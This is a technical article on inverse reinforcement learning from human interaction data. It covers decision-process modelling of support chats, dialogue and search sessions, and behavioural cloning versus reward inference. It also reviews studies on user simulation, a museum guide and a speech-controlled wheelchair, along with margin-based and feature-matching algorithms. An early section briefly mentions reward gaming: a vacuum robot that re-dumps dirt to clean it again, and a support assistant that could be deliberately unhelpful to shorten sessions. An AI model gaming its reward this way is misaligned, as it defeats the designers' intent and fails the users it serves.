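# Inverse reinforcement learning from human interaction data

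## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. An IRL method takes a record of what someone did and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers where the decision-maker is better off. Much of the early work concerned drivers, pilots and robots. Researchers have since applied the idea to how people use dialogue systems, search engines, feeds, and assistants built on large language models.

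Suppose a company runs a support assistant, a chat program that answers customers' questions. A customer types in a problem, reads the answer, then either asks a follow-up question or closes the window. The company logs the text and timing, but not whether the answer helped. A customer who leaves after one answer may have fixed the problem or may have given up. The company wants to know which, but can only infer it from the customer's behaviour.

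### The decision process

Most IRL work describes such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of one decision-maker who acts step by step. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of five things:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states the decision-maker can be in. A simplified version of the support example has three states: the problem is open, the problem is solved, or the customer has gone. $A$ is the set of actions, here asking and leaving. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, a follow-up question might solve the problem with probability $p$ and leave it open with probability $1-p$. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.) $R$ is the reward function.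 Suppose it is −1 for asking, which takes effort, 10 for leaving with the problem solved, and 0 for leaving with it open. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size.

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one session: open, ask, open, ask, solved, leave. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it brings on average from a given starting state:

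$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0\right]$$

where the policy supplies each action $a_t$. For the policy "ask until the problem is solved, then leave", the value $V$ from the open state satisfies $V = -1 + 0.9\,[10p + (1-p)V]$. If a follow-up works half the time, $V$ comes to about 6.4. If it works one time in ten, $V$ is about −0.5. Leaving at once is worth 0 in both cases. So a customer with exactly the same wants should persist with a good assistant and walk away from a poor one, and nobody can read the wants off the actions without knowing something about the odds the customer faced.

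### Two problems, one the reverse of the other

In direct reinforcement learning, the learner receives or can observe a reward and looks for a policy with a high value. It tries actions and does more of what worked. IRL, as Arora and Doshi define it, takes a set of demonstrations and an MDP with its reward missing, and looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations. A demonstration is a trajectory treated as an example of good behaviour, even if the person who produced it, like the customer, didn't intend it as one.

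Suppose the customer in the support example keeps asking about bills, where follow-ups work half the time, but leaves at once over technical faults, where they work one time in ten. Suppose also that each follow-up has a reward of $-1$ and a solved problem has an unknown reward $B$. Asking is worthwhile exactly when $0.9\,pB > 1$, where $p$ is the probability that a follow-up works. The billing sessions then imply that $B$ is above 2.2, and the fault sessions that it is below 11.1, so a solved problem is worth between about two and eleven follow-ups to this customer.

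The result is a range because many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. It also depends on a behaviour model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their actions. Here the assumption is that the customer knows the odds, cares equally about bills and faults, and always picks the better option, any of which could be false.

| | Direct reinforcement learning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
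|---|---|---|
| Input | A reward and an environment to act in | Demonstrations and, usually, an environment or a model of one |
| Output | A policy | A reward function, often with a policy that follows from it |
| Who supplies the objective | The designer, by writing it down | The people in the record, by what they did |
| How it fails | The policy earns a high reward and misses what the designer meant | The reward fits the record and misses what the people wanted |

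Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that rewards are hard to design and that an optimiser can exploit them in ways nobody intended. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. A support assistant rewarded for short sessions could do well by being so unhelpful that people leave.

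With IRL, the designer no longer writes that rule, but the behaviour model can reintroduce the mistake. A method that treats every early exit as a sign of satisfaction will infer the same reward for short sessions, and the data will appear to support it.

### Why the inverse problem contains the direct one

Checking whether a candidate reward explains a log requires working out what a person with that reward would have done, which is a direct reinforcement learning problem. Most IRL methods therefore nest two loops. The inner loop finds a good policy for the current guess at the reward. The outer loop compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess, and the process repeats until the two match. The fitting algorithms differ mainly in how they adjust the guess.

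With three states, the inner loop takes one line of algebra. In a realistic problem it can take a whole training run, and the method has to repeat it many times. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that imitating someone ought to be easier than reinforcement learning, yet the standard approach requires solving a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly. They prove that in the worst case the number of trial interactions grows exponentially with the length of the task, as the number of actions raised to the number of steps. Two actions and twenty steps already give about a million. They instead start the learner in states that the demonstrator reached, so it doesn't have to search for them. This removes the exponential growth, but in the worst case the learner's errors then grow with the square of the task's length.

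Other work changes the nested loop itself. Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, merge the two loops into one. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) goes further and trains the reward and the policy once each, by estimating the value of actions directly from the demonstrations. The paper presents this as a departure, which suggests that the nested loop was still standard in September 2026.

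### Copying the actions instead

Given the expense, why bother with a reward? Behavioural cloning does without one. It treats every recorded pair of state and action as a training example and fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. This is ordinary supervised learning, it needs no environment, and it can work very well. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the basic training of language models, which consists of predicting the next piece of human-written text, as behavioural cloning on a huge scale. In robotics, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), learning from recorded human demonstrations has solved tasks that the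 reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not.

A clone's errors can compound when it acts on its own. Suppose the company trains a clone of its customers as a user simulator, a program that stands in for human users when a developer trains or tests a system. Sooner or later the clone produces a slightly odd question. This moves the conversation to a place no real customer reached, where the clone has no examples to follow, so its next question is odder. Sun and van der Schaar give the standard result. If a clone errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the states the demonstrator visited, its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\varepsilon$. If it could instead train on the states it reaches itself, with the right action marked in each, the growth would be only $H\varepsilon$. For an error rate of 1% and a session of twenty steps, the expected number of mistakes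 would be 4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, ignoring a constant factor.

Getting the better figure requires a demonstrator who is available to say what the right action would have been. A driving instructor can do this, but the customers in a support log can no longer be asked.

In IRL, the policy acts in the environment during training, so Swamy and colleagues argue that it encounters the consequences of its own mistakes before anyone deploys it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) weighs the need for an environment, and the extra computation, against the prospect of better generalisation. When the policy being learned is that of a support assistant's customer, the environment is the assistant, so the method needs a working copy of the assistant that can answer questions that don't appear in the log.

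### What an explicit reward adds

A clone trained on the sessions of the earlier customer, who persists over bills and gives up on faults, learns to ask follow-ups about bills and to leave when the problem is a fault. If the company then improves the assistant so that follow-ups about faults also work half the time, the clone will still leave, whereas the inferred reward implies that the customer will start asking. This holds for every value of $B$ in the range, so the remaining uncertainty about the reward doesn't change the prediction.

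Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy useless, while the reward carries over or needs extending only to new states. Gammelli and colleagues use the example of a robot learning to cross a city from an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never passed. An IRL method can infer that the expert favours high speed limits and few stop signs, and can then choose sensible roads anywhere on the map. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) gives a similar example from the board game Go. A clone of a very strong player may reach a losing position unlike anything in its data, whereas a learner that has inferred the aim of winning can use trial and error to look for a way to recover.

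People can also inspect a reward. Someone at the company can read and dispute the claim that a solved problem is worth between two and eleven follow-up questions. This advantage is largest when the reward is a weighted sum of features (measured properties of a state, an answer or a session), because each weight then expresses a trade-off. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which an IRL method learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, and direct reinforcement learning then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. A reward inside a large neural network is much harder to read, but it still has uses that a cloned policy lacks. Sun and van der Schaar note that a system can use it to score several candidate answers and discard the poor ones before a user sees any.

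IRL is not always the right choice. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests asking whether the reward or the policy describes the behaviour more simply. If customers all open with the same three words, the policy is simpler and copying it is enough. The reward is simpler when customers ask a thousand different questions in pursuit of the same few things. The benefit of IRL also depends on estimating the reward accurately, because predicting behaviour under changed conditions requires an accurate reward. Zeng and Garcia object to some of the faster methods for this reason, since those methods reduce computation by estimating the reward less accurately.

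### Asking people to compare

There is a more direct way to learn a reward from people, which is to ask them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language-model assistants, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. As Sun and van der Schaar set it out, a reward model $r$ then learns to give the preferred response the higher score, on the assumption that

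$$P(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\right)}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the two responses. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Direct reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to earn a high score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The practical attraction is that picking the better of two answers is far easier than writing an ideal one.

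Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a form of IRL, since it too infers a reward from human data. That's reasonable, but annotators' comparisons and logs of ordinary use are very different to work with. An annotator sees both options and answers a question that the researchers chose. The customer saw only one answer and may have left for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call. Logs of ordinary use are cheap and plentiful, and they come from people with a real problem to solve. But inferring a reward from them depends much more on the behaviour model, which must connect the reward to a whole sequence of actions that nobody meant as a judgement.

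### From robots to interactive systems

Control theorists and economists worked on versions of the inverse problem before machine learning researchers did. Swamy and colleagues trace it to work from 1964 in control theory and 1994 in economics. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning as finding the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Part of the motive was scientific, since the reward functions of humans and animals cannot be observed directly.

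Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The paper assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. Two of its three algorithms require the whole policy, but the third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which is all a log contains. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and most later arguments for IRL expand on that claim.

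The case for using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on interactive systems came from spoken dialogue. In the late 1990s, developers began to use reinforcement learning to train dialogue managers, the components that decide what a system says next, in the hope of making conversations measurably more natural. But the algorithms needed a reward after each interaction, and Pietquin (2013), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, observed that the designer generally made one up. The systems therefore still depended on the designer's expertise, which learning from data should have made less necessary. Pietquin proposed learning the reward by watching expert humans, and using IRL to simulate users, group them, and help a person and a machine adapt to each other.

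Search engines had the same problem. *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (2018) found that earlier work built rewards by hand from clicks, or from a standard score for how near the top of the page the relevant results appear. It proposed recovering the reward from recorded interactions between the system and its users instead.

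## Writing a conversation or a session as a decision process

Before inferring a reward from a log of conversations, a researcher has to divide the log into states and actions. This requires choosing an agent, the party whose decisions the model will explain, and treating everything else as the environment that responds to it. The researcher must also decide what a state contains and how much behaviour counts as one action. These choices largely determine whose preferences the reward will describe.

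Suppose a customer asks the support assistant why a bill has gone up, the assistant asks for an account number, and the customer leaves. With the customer as the agent, the request for a number belongs to the environment, and the question is what somebody must want in order to leave at that point. With the assistant as the agent, the departure belongs to the environment, and the question is what aim would justify asking for the number. The log is the same, but one analysis produces a reward for customers and the other a reward for assistants, and nothing guarantees that they agree. (A model can also treat both sides as decision-makers, which takes the mathematics of games.)

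### The user as the agent

Speech researchers first modeled the user as the agent because they needed simulated users. Training a dialogue manager by reinforcement learning takes more conversations than existing collections contain, so developers generate the rest with a user simulator. Developers built most simulators to reproduce the statistics of a recorded collection, such as how often people confirm a detail. In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011) instead treated simulation as imitation. They inferred a reward that the recorded users seemed to be pursuing, so that a simulator could maximize the same reward. According to the survey *State of the Art of User Simulation approaches for conversational information retrieval* (2022), their experiment used conversations about tourist information.

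As with the support customer, an inferred reward can still predict behaviour after the system changes. A dialogue manager's policy changes constantly during reinforcement learning. Pietquin (*Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, 2012) points out that people adapt to the system they are talking to. Pietquin and Hastie (*A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, 2012) expect a simulator with the users' own reward to adapt in the same way.

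Pietquin and Hastie assume that users unconsciously try to maximise their satisfaction. They accept that people make mistakes by their own standards and that satisfaction differs from person to person. Pietquin, who also co-authored the 2011 study, called the method only a possible answer to the problem of adaptation.

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, wanted to learn the user's reward in order to evaluate and personalise search engines and recommender systems. They tried the idea on logs from an archaeological museum, where visitors could call up information at points around the exhibition. Each point covered one of eight topics, such as food, religion or death, and offered three objects. A state consisted of the topic, the object's place in the order of three, and the time spent on it (up to 30 seconds, 30 to 90 seconds, or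 longer), which gave 72 states. An action was the choice of the next topic. The reward was a weighted sum of 14 features, one for each topic, each place in the order and each band of time.

Five months of logs held about 21,000 sessions. Li and colleagues dropped those with no interactions or without necessary details such as the visitor's age, which left 4,694. They fitted one reward to the 1,135 children's sessions and another to the 3,559 adults' sessions. Food had the highest weight in both groups. Architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children. Death had a weight of 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children, which Li and colleagues attributed to children's curiosity about scary things.

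That last comparison is unreliable because only the differences between topic weights within a group are meaningful. Every state has exactly one topic, so adding the same amount to all eight weights would not change anyone's behaviour. The children's weights are higher on seven of the eight topics. Subtracting each group's average weight reduces the difference between the groups on death from 0.51 to about 0.15, and death ranks near the bottom for both.

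The choice of actions matters even more. In this model a visitor decides only which topic to see next. The object the visitor looks at, and the time spent there, come from the transition function, which Li and colleagues estimated by counting. Standing in front of one object for two minutes is therefore not a decision in the model, though it is probably the best sign of interest in the whole log. The order of the objects raises a related problem. Children's reward had a weight of 0.94 for the first object and just over 0.7 for the other two, while adults' weights were nearly equal. Li and colleagues explain that most children look only at the objects at the front. This may be a habit of pressing the first button, but it appears in the fitted reward as a preference.

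Even so, the reward in both projects is meant to be the user's, so a designer can ask what would serve that user better. A later method, the Interactive System Optimizer, changes the system to suit the inferred reward.

### The expert as the agent

When the system is the agent, the user is the environment and the reward describes good service. Demonstrations then have to come from someone who already provides good service, usually a person doing the system's job.

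This line of work began with a proposal in 2008 and an experiment in 2010. Paek and Pieraccini (2008), in *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, assessed how useful machine learning could be to developers of commercial dialogue systems. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, credit them with suggesting IRL on conversations between people, so that a system could learn to mimic human operators. Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs*, tried the idea by learning a reward from Wizard-of-Oz dialogues, in which a hidden human expert, the wizard, chooses the replies in place of the dialogue manager. The task was slot filling, where the system collects a fixed set of details, such as a place and a price range, before it can answer.

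A reward learned this way describes good service only if the expert gave good service, and Pietquin and Hastie give three reasons to doubt that. Human operators often follow a script shaped like a decision tree, so a method that imitates them may only recover the script. Operators who are free to improvise may still not do what satisfies callers most. And people talk differently to a human than to a machine. Using a wizard, a hidden human who plays the machine, partly addresses the third objection because users can believe they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't address the other two. Rieser and Lemon (2011), who also started from Wizard-of-Oz data, found that a policy optimised by reinforcement learning did better than the average wizard's strategy.

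Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara (2014) give the fullest report of the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Conversational Agents in a Virtual Environment*. They worked on a French game that promotes careers in the plastics industry. The player explores a factory and builds a joystick to free an uncle trapped in a video game, and characters there give information and help. A hand-written reward function for dialogue usually rewards finishing the task and penalises length. That suits someone booking a train, but players in this game may not know how to do the task and sometimes talk to the characters just for fun.

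Seven people played the game's characters in 1,250 conversations, taking 6,845 turns to the players' 3,610. Chandramohan and colleagues had used recordings of people talking to a rule-based dialogue manager, but Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara preferred conversations between humans because system errors can make people respond oddly. They modelled each of the game's twelve conversations separately, using 32 to 432 states. The character could explain how to reach a goal, give help, ask what the player wanted, acknowledge, wait, deal with an unrelated remark or say goodbye.

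The main measure was policy loss, the share of the experts' recorded actions on which the learned policy would have chosen differently. In the shortest conversation, the policy learned from the inferred reward had a loss of 0.66, compared with 0.73 for one trained on random rewards and 0.79 for one trained on rewards based on how often experts had visited each state. The inferred reward beat both alternatives in eight of the twelve conversations, but its lowest loss in any conversation was 0.64, so the policy still differed from the experts on nearly two-thirds of their actions. In the conversation with 432 states, it took about seven days to compute and did worse than the visit counts.

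The learned characters gave information and help when players asked, but they usually failed to end the conversation and sometimes repeated themselves. Some of the repetition may come from the definition of the state, which includes only the last goal the character talked about. Once the conversation has moved on to a second goal, the character cannot tell that it has already explained the first. A better reward would not fix this, because the policy chooses actions based only on the state.

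El Asri and colleagues describe a common simplification that limits the reward in the same way. To keep the number of states manageable, designers record whether a detail such as the type of food is empty, filled or confirmed, but not its value, such as Italian. A reward defined on these states therefore cannot represent a preference about food.

### When the agent cannot see the state

All of this assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, but a spoken dialogue system can never be certain of the state of the conversation. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) explains that speech recognition errors are common and cannot be detected reliably. The user's goal is also hidden, even when the system recognizes every word correctly.

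A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for this. It adds a set of observations to the MDP, along with the probability of each observation in each state. The agent works from a belief $b$, which gives a probability to every state. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it revises the belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

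The sum uses the transition function $T$ to predict the next state from the old belief. The factor before it gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2014), in *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare*, describe an example from SmartWheeler, a wheelchair that takes spoken commands. A rider said "turn right a little", the speech recogniser returned "10 writer little", and the wheelchair asked the rider to repeat the command. Suppose the system had already assigned a 60% probability to the rider wanting a small right turn, and that the recogniser produces this kind of string 9% of the time when the rider wants that turn and 1% of the time otherwise. If the rider's intention has not changed, the new belief is $0.6 \times 0.09$ divided by $0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.4 \times 0.01$, or about 93%,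 and the wheelchair can reasonably turn. Chinaei and Chaib-draa's model, which was trained on the recordings and takes earlier utterances into account, assigned the correct answer a probability of 90%.

Their data came from 17 dialogues with 2,853 utterances, and they used the riders' intentions as the states. The reward they inferred with IRL led to the expert's action in every state. However, the "expert" was a strategy that their own model had computed, so the experiment tested the algorithm without using any caregiver's judgement. They planned to use caregivers' strategies next. The features also kept the reward from distinguishing some actions. Each intention had one keyword, and since "turn right a little" and "follow the right wall" shared the keyword "right", the reward gave both actions the same score in both states.

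Partial observability makes IRL harder because experts act on what they believe, so a researcher has to reconstruct their beliefs as well as the reward. This is a problem with Wizard-of-Oz data because, as El Asri and colleagues note, speech recognition problems are difficult to reproduce in them. A wizard who hears the caller clearly has little reason to ask for a repeat. If the researcher assumes that the wizard was working from the recogniser's garbled text, they will wrongly infer that the wizard dislikes asking. A system trained on that reward would then guess what the caller said when it should ask for a repeat.

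Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara used an ordinary MDP because their characters were chatbots, with no speech to mishear. When the user is the agent, the difficulty shifts to the researcher, because users generally know their own goals but the researcher does not. Pietquin notes that goals and mental states are tricky to annotate after the fact.

### How much counts as one action

Research on dialogue systems usually treats each turn as one time step. El Asri and colleagues define a turn as running from one speech recognition result to the next. The action is typically a dialogue act, a label such as "confirm the price range" that doesn't record the wording. This keeps the list of actions short, but the reward cannot reflect tone or clarity, since a curt confirmation and a friendly one are the same action.

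People also do several things in one turn. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) observes that simulators rarely represent this, because the number of possible combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten acts, for example, can form 820 ordered sequences of one, two or three different acts. The paper's model generates a sequence of acts instead of choosing from a list of every combination.

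For a language model, the smallest natural unit is the token, a word or a piece of one. The state is the text so far, and the transition function just adds the next token to it, so no model of the user is needed until the answer is complete. But an answer of 200 tokens involves 200 decisions, few of which matter to the reader individually. The discount factor also has to change, because at 0.9 per token, a reward given at the end of a helpful 200-token answer would count for less than a billionth of its size at the first token.

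Treating the whole answer as one action fits the way people judge answers and the way the reward model in RLHF scores them. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible answers of 200 tokens, so a method can compare only a small sample of them. If the decision process also ends with the answer, it leaves out the customer's follow-up question, which may be the only evidence of whether the answer worked.

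The unit also affects when rewards arrive. El Asri and colleagues took 600 simulated conversations about restaurants, each with a single overall score, and trained one policy on rewards that arrived only at the end and another on rewards that their method spread over the turns. On 200 new simulated conversations, the end-only policy averaged 0.007 and the spread-out one 0.13. The 95% intervals extend about 0.1 either way and overlap, so this is only weak evidence for spreading the reward.

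### What the log leaves out

A log contains only what people did with the options they had, however a researcher divides it up. If a customer never saw a button for reaching a human operator, but the model lists "ask for an operator" among the available actions, the inferred reward will include a reluctance to ask that the customer never showed.

Gaps in the data also affect the transition function. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara estimated how players respond by counting outcomes in their recordings and adding 0.1 to each count, so that no outcome had a probability of zero. If a situation never occurred, their formula gives every outcome the same probability, although the recordings contain no evidence for this. In the wheelchair data, Chinaei and Chaib-draa could learn only 11 of the 24 intentions they wanted, mainly because the others were rare or absent. Parking was one of the intentions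 they could not learn, so their model has no state for a rider who wants to park.

Logs rarely record why a user left. *Clustering Behaviors Of Spoken Dialogue Systems Users* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2012) includes hanging up as an action in one user model and adds a yes-or-no entry for annoyance to the state in another. Such an entry could distinguish callers who leave because they have finished from those who leave because they are annoyed. But annoyance isn't in the recording, so someone has to annotate it or infer it from behaviour. If the researcher marks callers as annoyed whenever the system repeats a question, the reward will depend on the researcher's assumption that repeated questions annoy people. In the museum study, the people who left soonest are missing because Li and colleagues removed every session without an interaction.

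A log also mixes records from people who want different things. Li and colleagues give the example of a search for "panda", where a child will probably click on a picture and an adult may prefer an encyclopedia article. A measure based on clicks counts both searches as successes, and a single reward fitted to both would describe someone who mildly likes each result. Li and colleagues could separate children from adults because the museum's visitors had entered their ages, but most logs have no such label.

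Chandramohan and colleagues tried to find the groups from behaviour alone. An experienced caller may give the place, price and cuisine all at once, while a newcomer waits for each question, and they warn that a simulator trained on everyone may represent no one. Conversations are hard to compare directly because they differ in length. So for each conversation they added up the features $\phi$ of the states it passed through, discounting later ones:

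$$\delta = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$$

where $H$ is the last step. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\theta$, then the discounted reward for the conversation is $\theta^{\top}\delta$. The vector $\delta$ itself doesn't depend on the weights, so the researchers could compute it without inferring a reward, and then use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar vectors.

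They first tested this on 3,000 simulated conversations, 1,544 from an artificial expert and 1,456 from an artificial novice. They set the algorithm to find two groups, and it produced groups of 1,549 and 1,451 whose patterns of behaviour matched those of the expert and the novice. They then applied it to 480 conversations between real people and a restaurant information system, and settled on four clusters. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a conversation and the centre of its cluster was between 0.55 and 0.70, compared with 0.40 when all the conversations were treated as one group.

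The result for real people is much less secure. This kind of clustering tends to raise similarity within groups even when there are no distinct types to find. Chandramohan and colleagues also compared how often people in different clusters performed each action, but they reported this only for one cluster against the other three, and they left open what distinguishes the clusters. A companion paper, *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used IRL to build a separate simulator for each behaviour in a collection and reported that the method worked. Separate simulators reduce the pooling but don't eliminate it, because the largest of the four clusters held 207 of the 480 conversations, and a simulator trained on it would still model all those callers as wanting the same things.

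## Fitting a reward to recorded behaviour

After dividing a log into states and actions, a researcher computes the reward. Most of the mathematics for this still comes from four families of methods, all published by 2010. Each combines a model of behaviour with a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the data.

### Rewards that make the record optimal

The oldest method, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for rewards under which the recorded policy would be optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the condition in a form that standard software can solve. Let $R$ be a list with one reward for each state, and let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. Write $a^*$ for whichever action the recorded policy takes. The values of the states under that policy satisfy $v =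 R + \gamma P_{a^*} v$, which gives $v = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to better next states:

$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a^*$$

These are linear inequalities in $R$. Two inequalities of the same kind gave the earlier result that a solved problem is worth between 2.2 and 11.1 follow-ups.

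A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies all of them, since every policy is optimal when nothing matters. The method therefore needs a way to pick a more informative reward, and it maximises

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a^*} \big(P_{a^*}(s) - P_a(s)\big)\, v \;-\; \lambda \sum_{s} |R(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities and an upper limit on the size of any reward. Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of the table for state $s$. The first sum is the margin, the amount by which the recorded action beats the runner-up, added over the states. The second is a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero, and the researcher sets its strength, $\lambda$. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. On a grid of 256 cells, Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward in 1.65 seconds, and the best policy under it agreed with the original policy in 94% of cells.

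Neither the margin nor the penalty comes from the data, but together they can determine the answer. For the customer who persists over bills and gives up on faults, if the cost of a follow-up is fixed at 1, every margin is a linear function of the value of a solution, so the total is greatest at one end of the permitted range. The method returns a value of 11.1 when $\lambda$ is small and 2.2 when it is large. At 11.1 the customer would be indifferent between pursuing a fault and leaving, but in the log they always leave.

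Zhu and colleagues prove that when only the penalty limits the size of the rewards, any $\lambda$ above a certain threshold produces a zero reward. This useless result is also likely when the record is inconsistent, for instance because someone pursued one goal and then another. To avoid it, they split the record where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece. This would work for a customer who sorts out a bill and then a fault, provided that a person or another algorithm can find where the goal changes.

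### Matching feature expectations

With thousands of states, a separate reward for each is impractical. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s)$. The value of a policy then depends on the policy only through its feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that it produces on average:

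$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right], \qquad V^{\pi} = \theta^{\top}\mu(\pi)$$

This is the average of the vector $\delta$ that Chandramohan and colleagues used to cluster callers.

Suppose the company examines 100 support sessions and measures two features: whether the problem was solved and how many follow-ups the customer asked. Sixty sessions end with the problem solved at once, so their features are (1, 0). Thirty end with it solved after one follow-up, which gives (1, 1). In the other ten, the customer gives up without a follow-up, which gives (0, 0). If we ignore the discount, the recorded feature expectations are $\mu_E = (0.9, 0.3)$. Suppose also, for now, that a customer can choose which of these three kinds of session to have.

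Feature expectations matter because a learner that matches them also matches the person's performance, even if it never finds out what the person wanted. If the true weights $\theta^*$ have length at most 1, and a policy $\tilde{\pi}$ has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded ones, then

$$\left|V^{\tilde{\pi}} - V^{E}\right| = \left|\theta^{*\top}\big(\mu(\tilde{\pi}) - \mu_E\big)\right| \le \|\theta^*\|\,\|\mu(\tilde{\pi}) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon$$

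where both values use the true reward. The guarantee covers only what the features measure. If customers also care about politeness and no feature records it, a policy can match both averages and still be rude. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss grows in proportion to the largest piece of reward that the features miss.

To find such a policy, they give two algorithms. One chooses, in each round, the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. The simpler one works by projection:

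1. Start with any policy, and call its feature expectations $\bar{\mu}$.
2. Set the weights to $\theta = \mu_E - \bar{\mu}$, so that whatever the person had more of than the learner becomes desirable.
3. Find the best policy for those weights by direct reinforcement learning, and compute its feature expectations.
4. Move $\bar{\mu}$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line joining it to the new policy's feature expectations. Return to step 2 unless the gap is already below $\varepsilon$.

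In the support example, the algorithm starts with the policy of giving up, at (0, 0). The weights are then (0.9, 0.3), and the best session has a solution and a follow-up, at (1, 1). The nearest point on the line between these policies is (0.6, 0.6), so the next weights are (0.3, −0.3), and the best session is one solved at once. The third weights are about (0.07, 0.05). The weight on a follow-up goes from positive to negative to slightly positive, but the algorithm still approaches the right behaviour, a mixture in which 60% of sessions are solved at once, 30% are solved with a follow-up and 10% are given up.

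Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. A company can still use it to simulate a customer, but can't rely on it to learn how much its customers dislike follow-ups.

They also bound the amount of data needed. With $k$ features and a permitted failure probability $p_0$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{p_0}$$

trajectories. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, about 1,750 sessions guarantee a loss of at most 1 on a scale where the total reward can reach 10. This is a worst case, and the method can manage with much less. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one of hitting as many cars as possible. From 15 features, the algorithm produced policies that imitated every style, although a person chose the final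 policy by looking at the candidates. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful driver and 0.23 for the reckless one, which makes sense, but nothing in the theory guaranteed it.

### Allowing for mistakes

Only a reward of zero makes all three kinds of support session optimal. If solving the problem at once is as good as giving up, the reward for a solution must be zero, and if a follow-up makes no difference, its penalty must also be zero. We therefore can't learn anything about the reward from these 100 sessions using a behaviour model that requires perfect choices.

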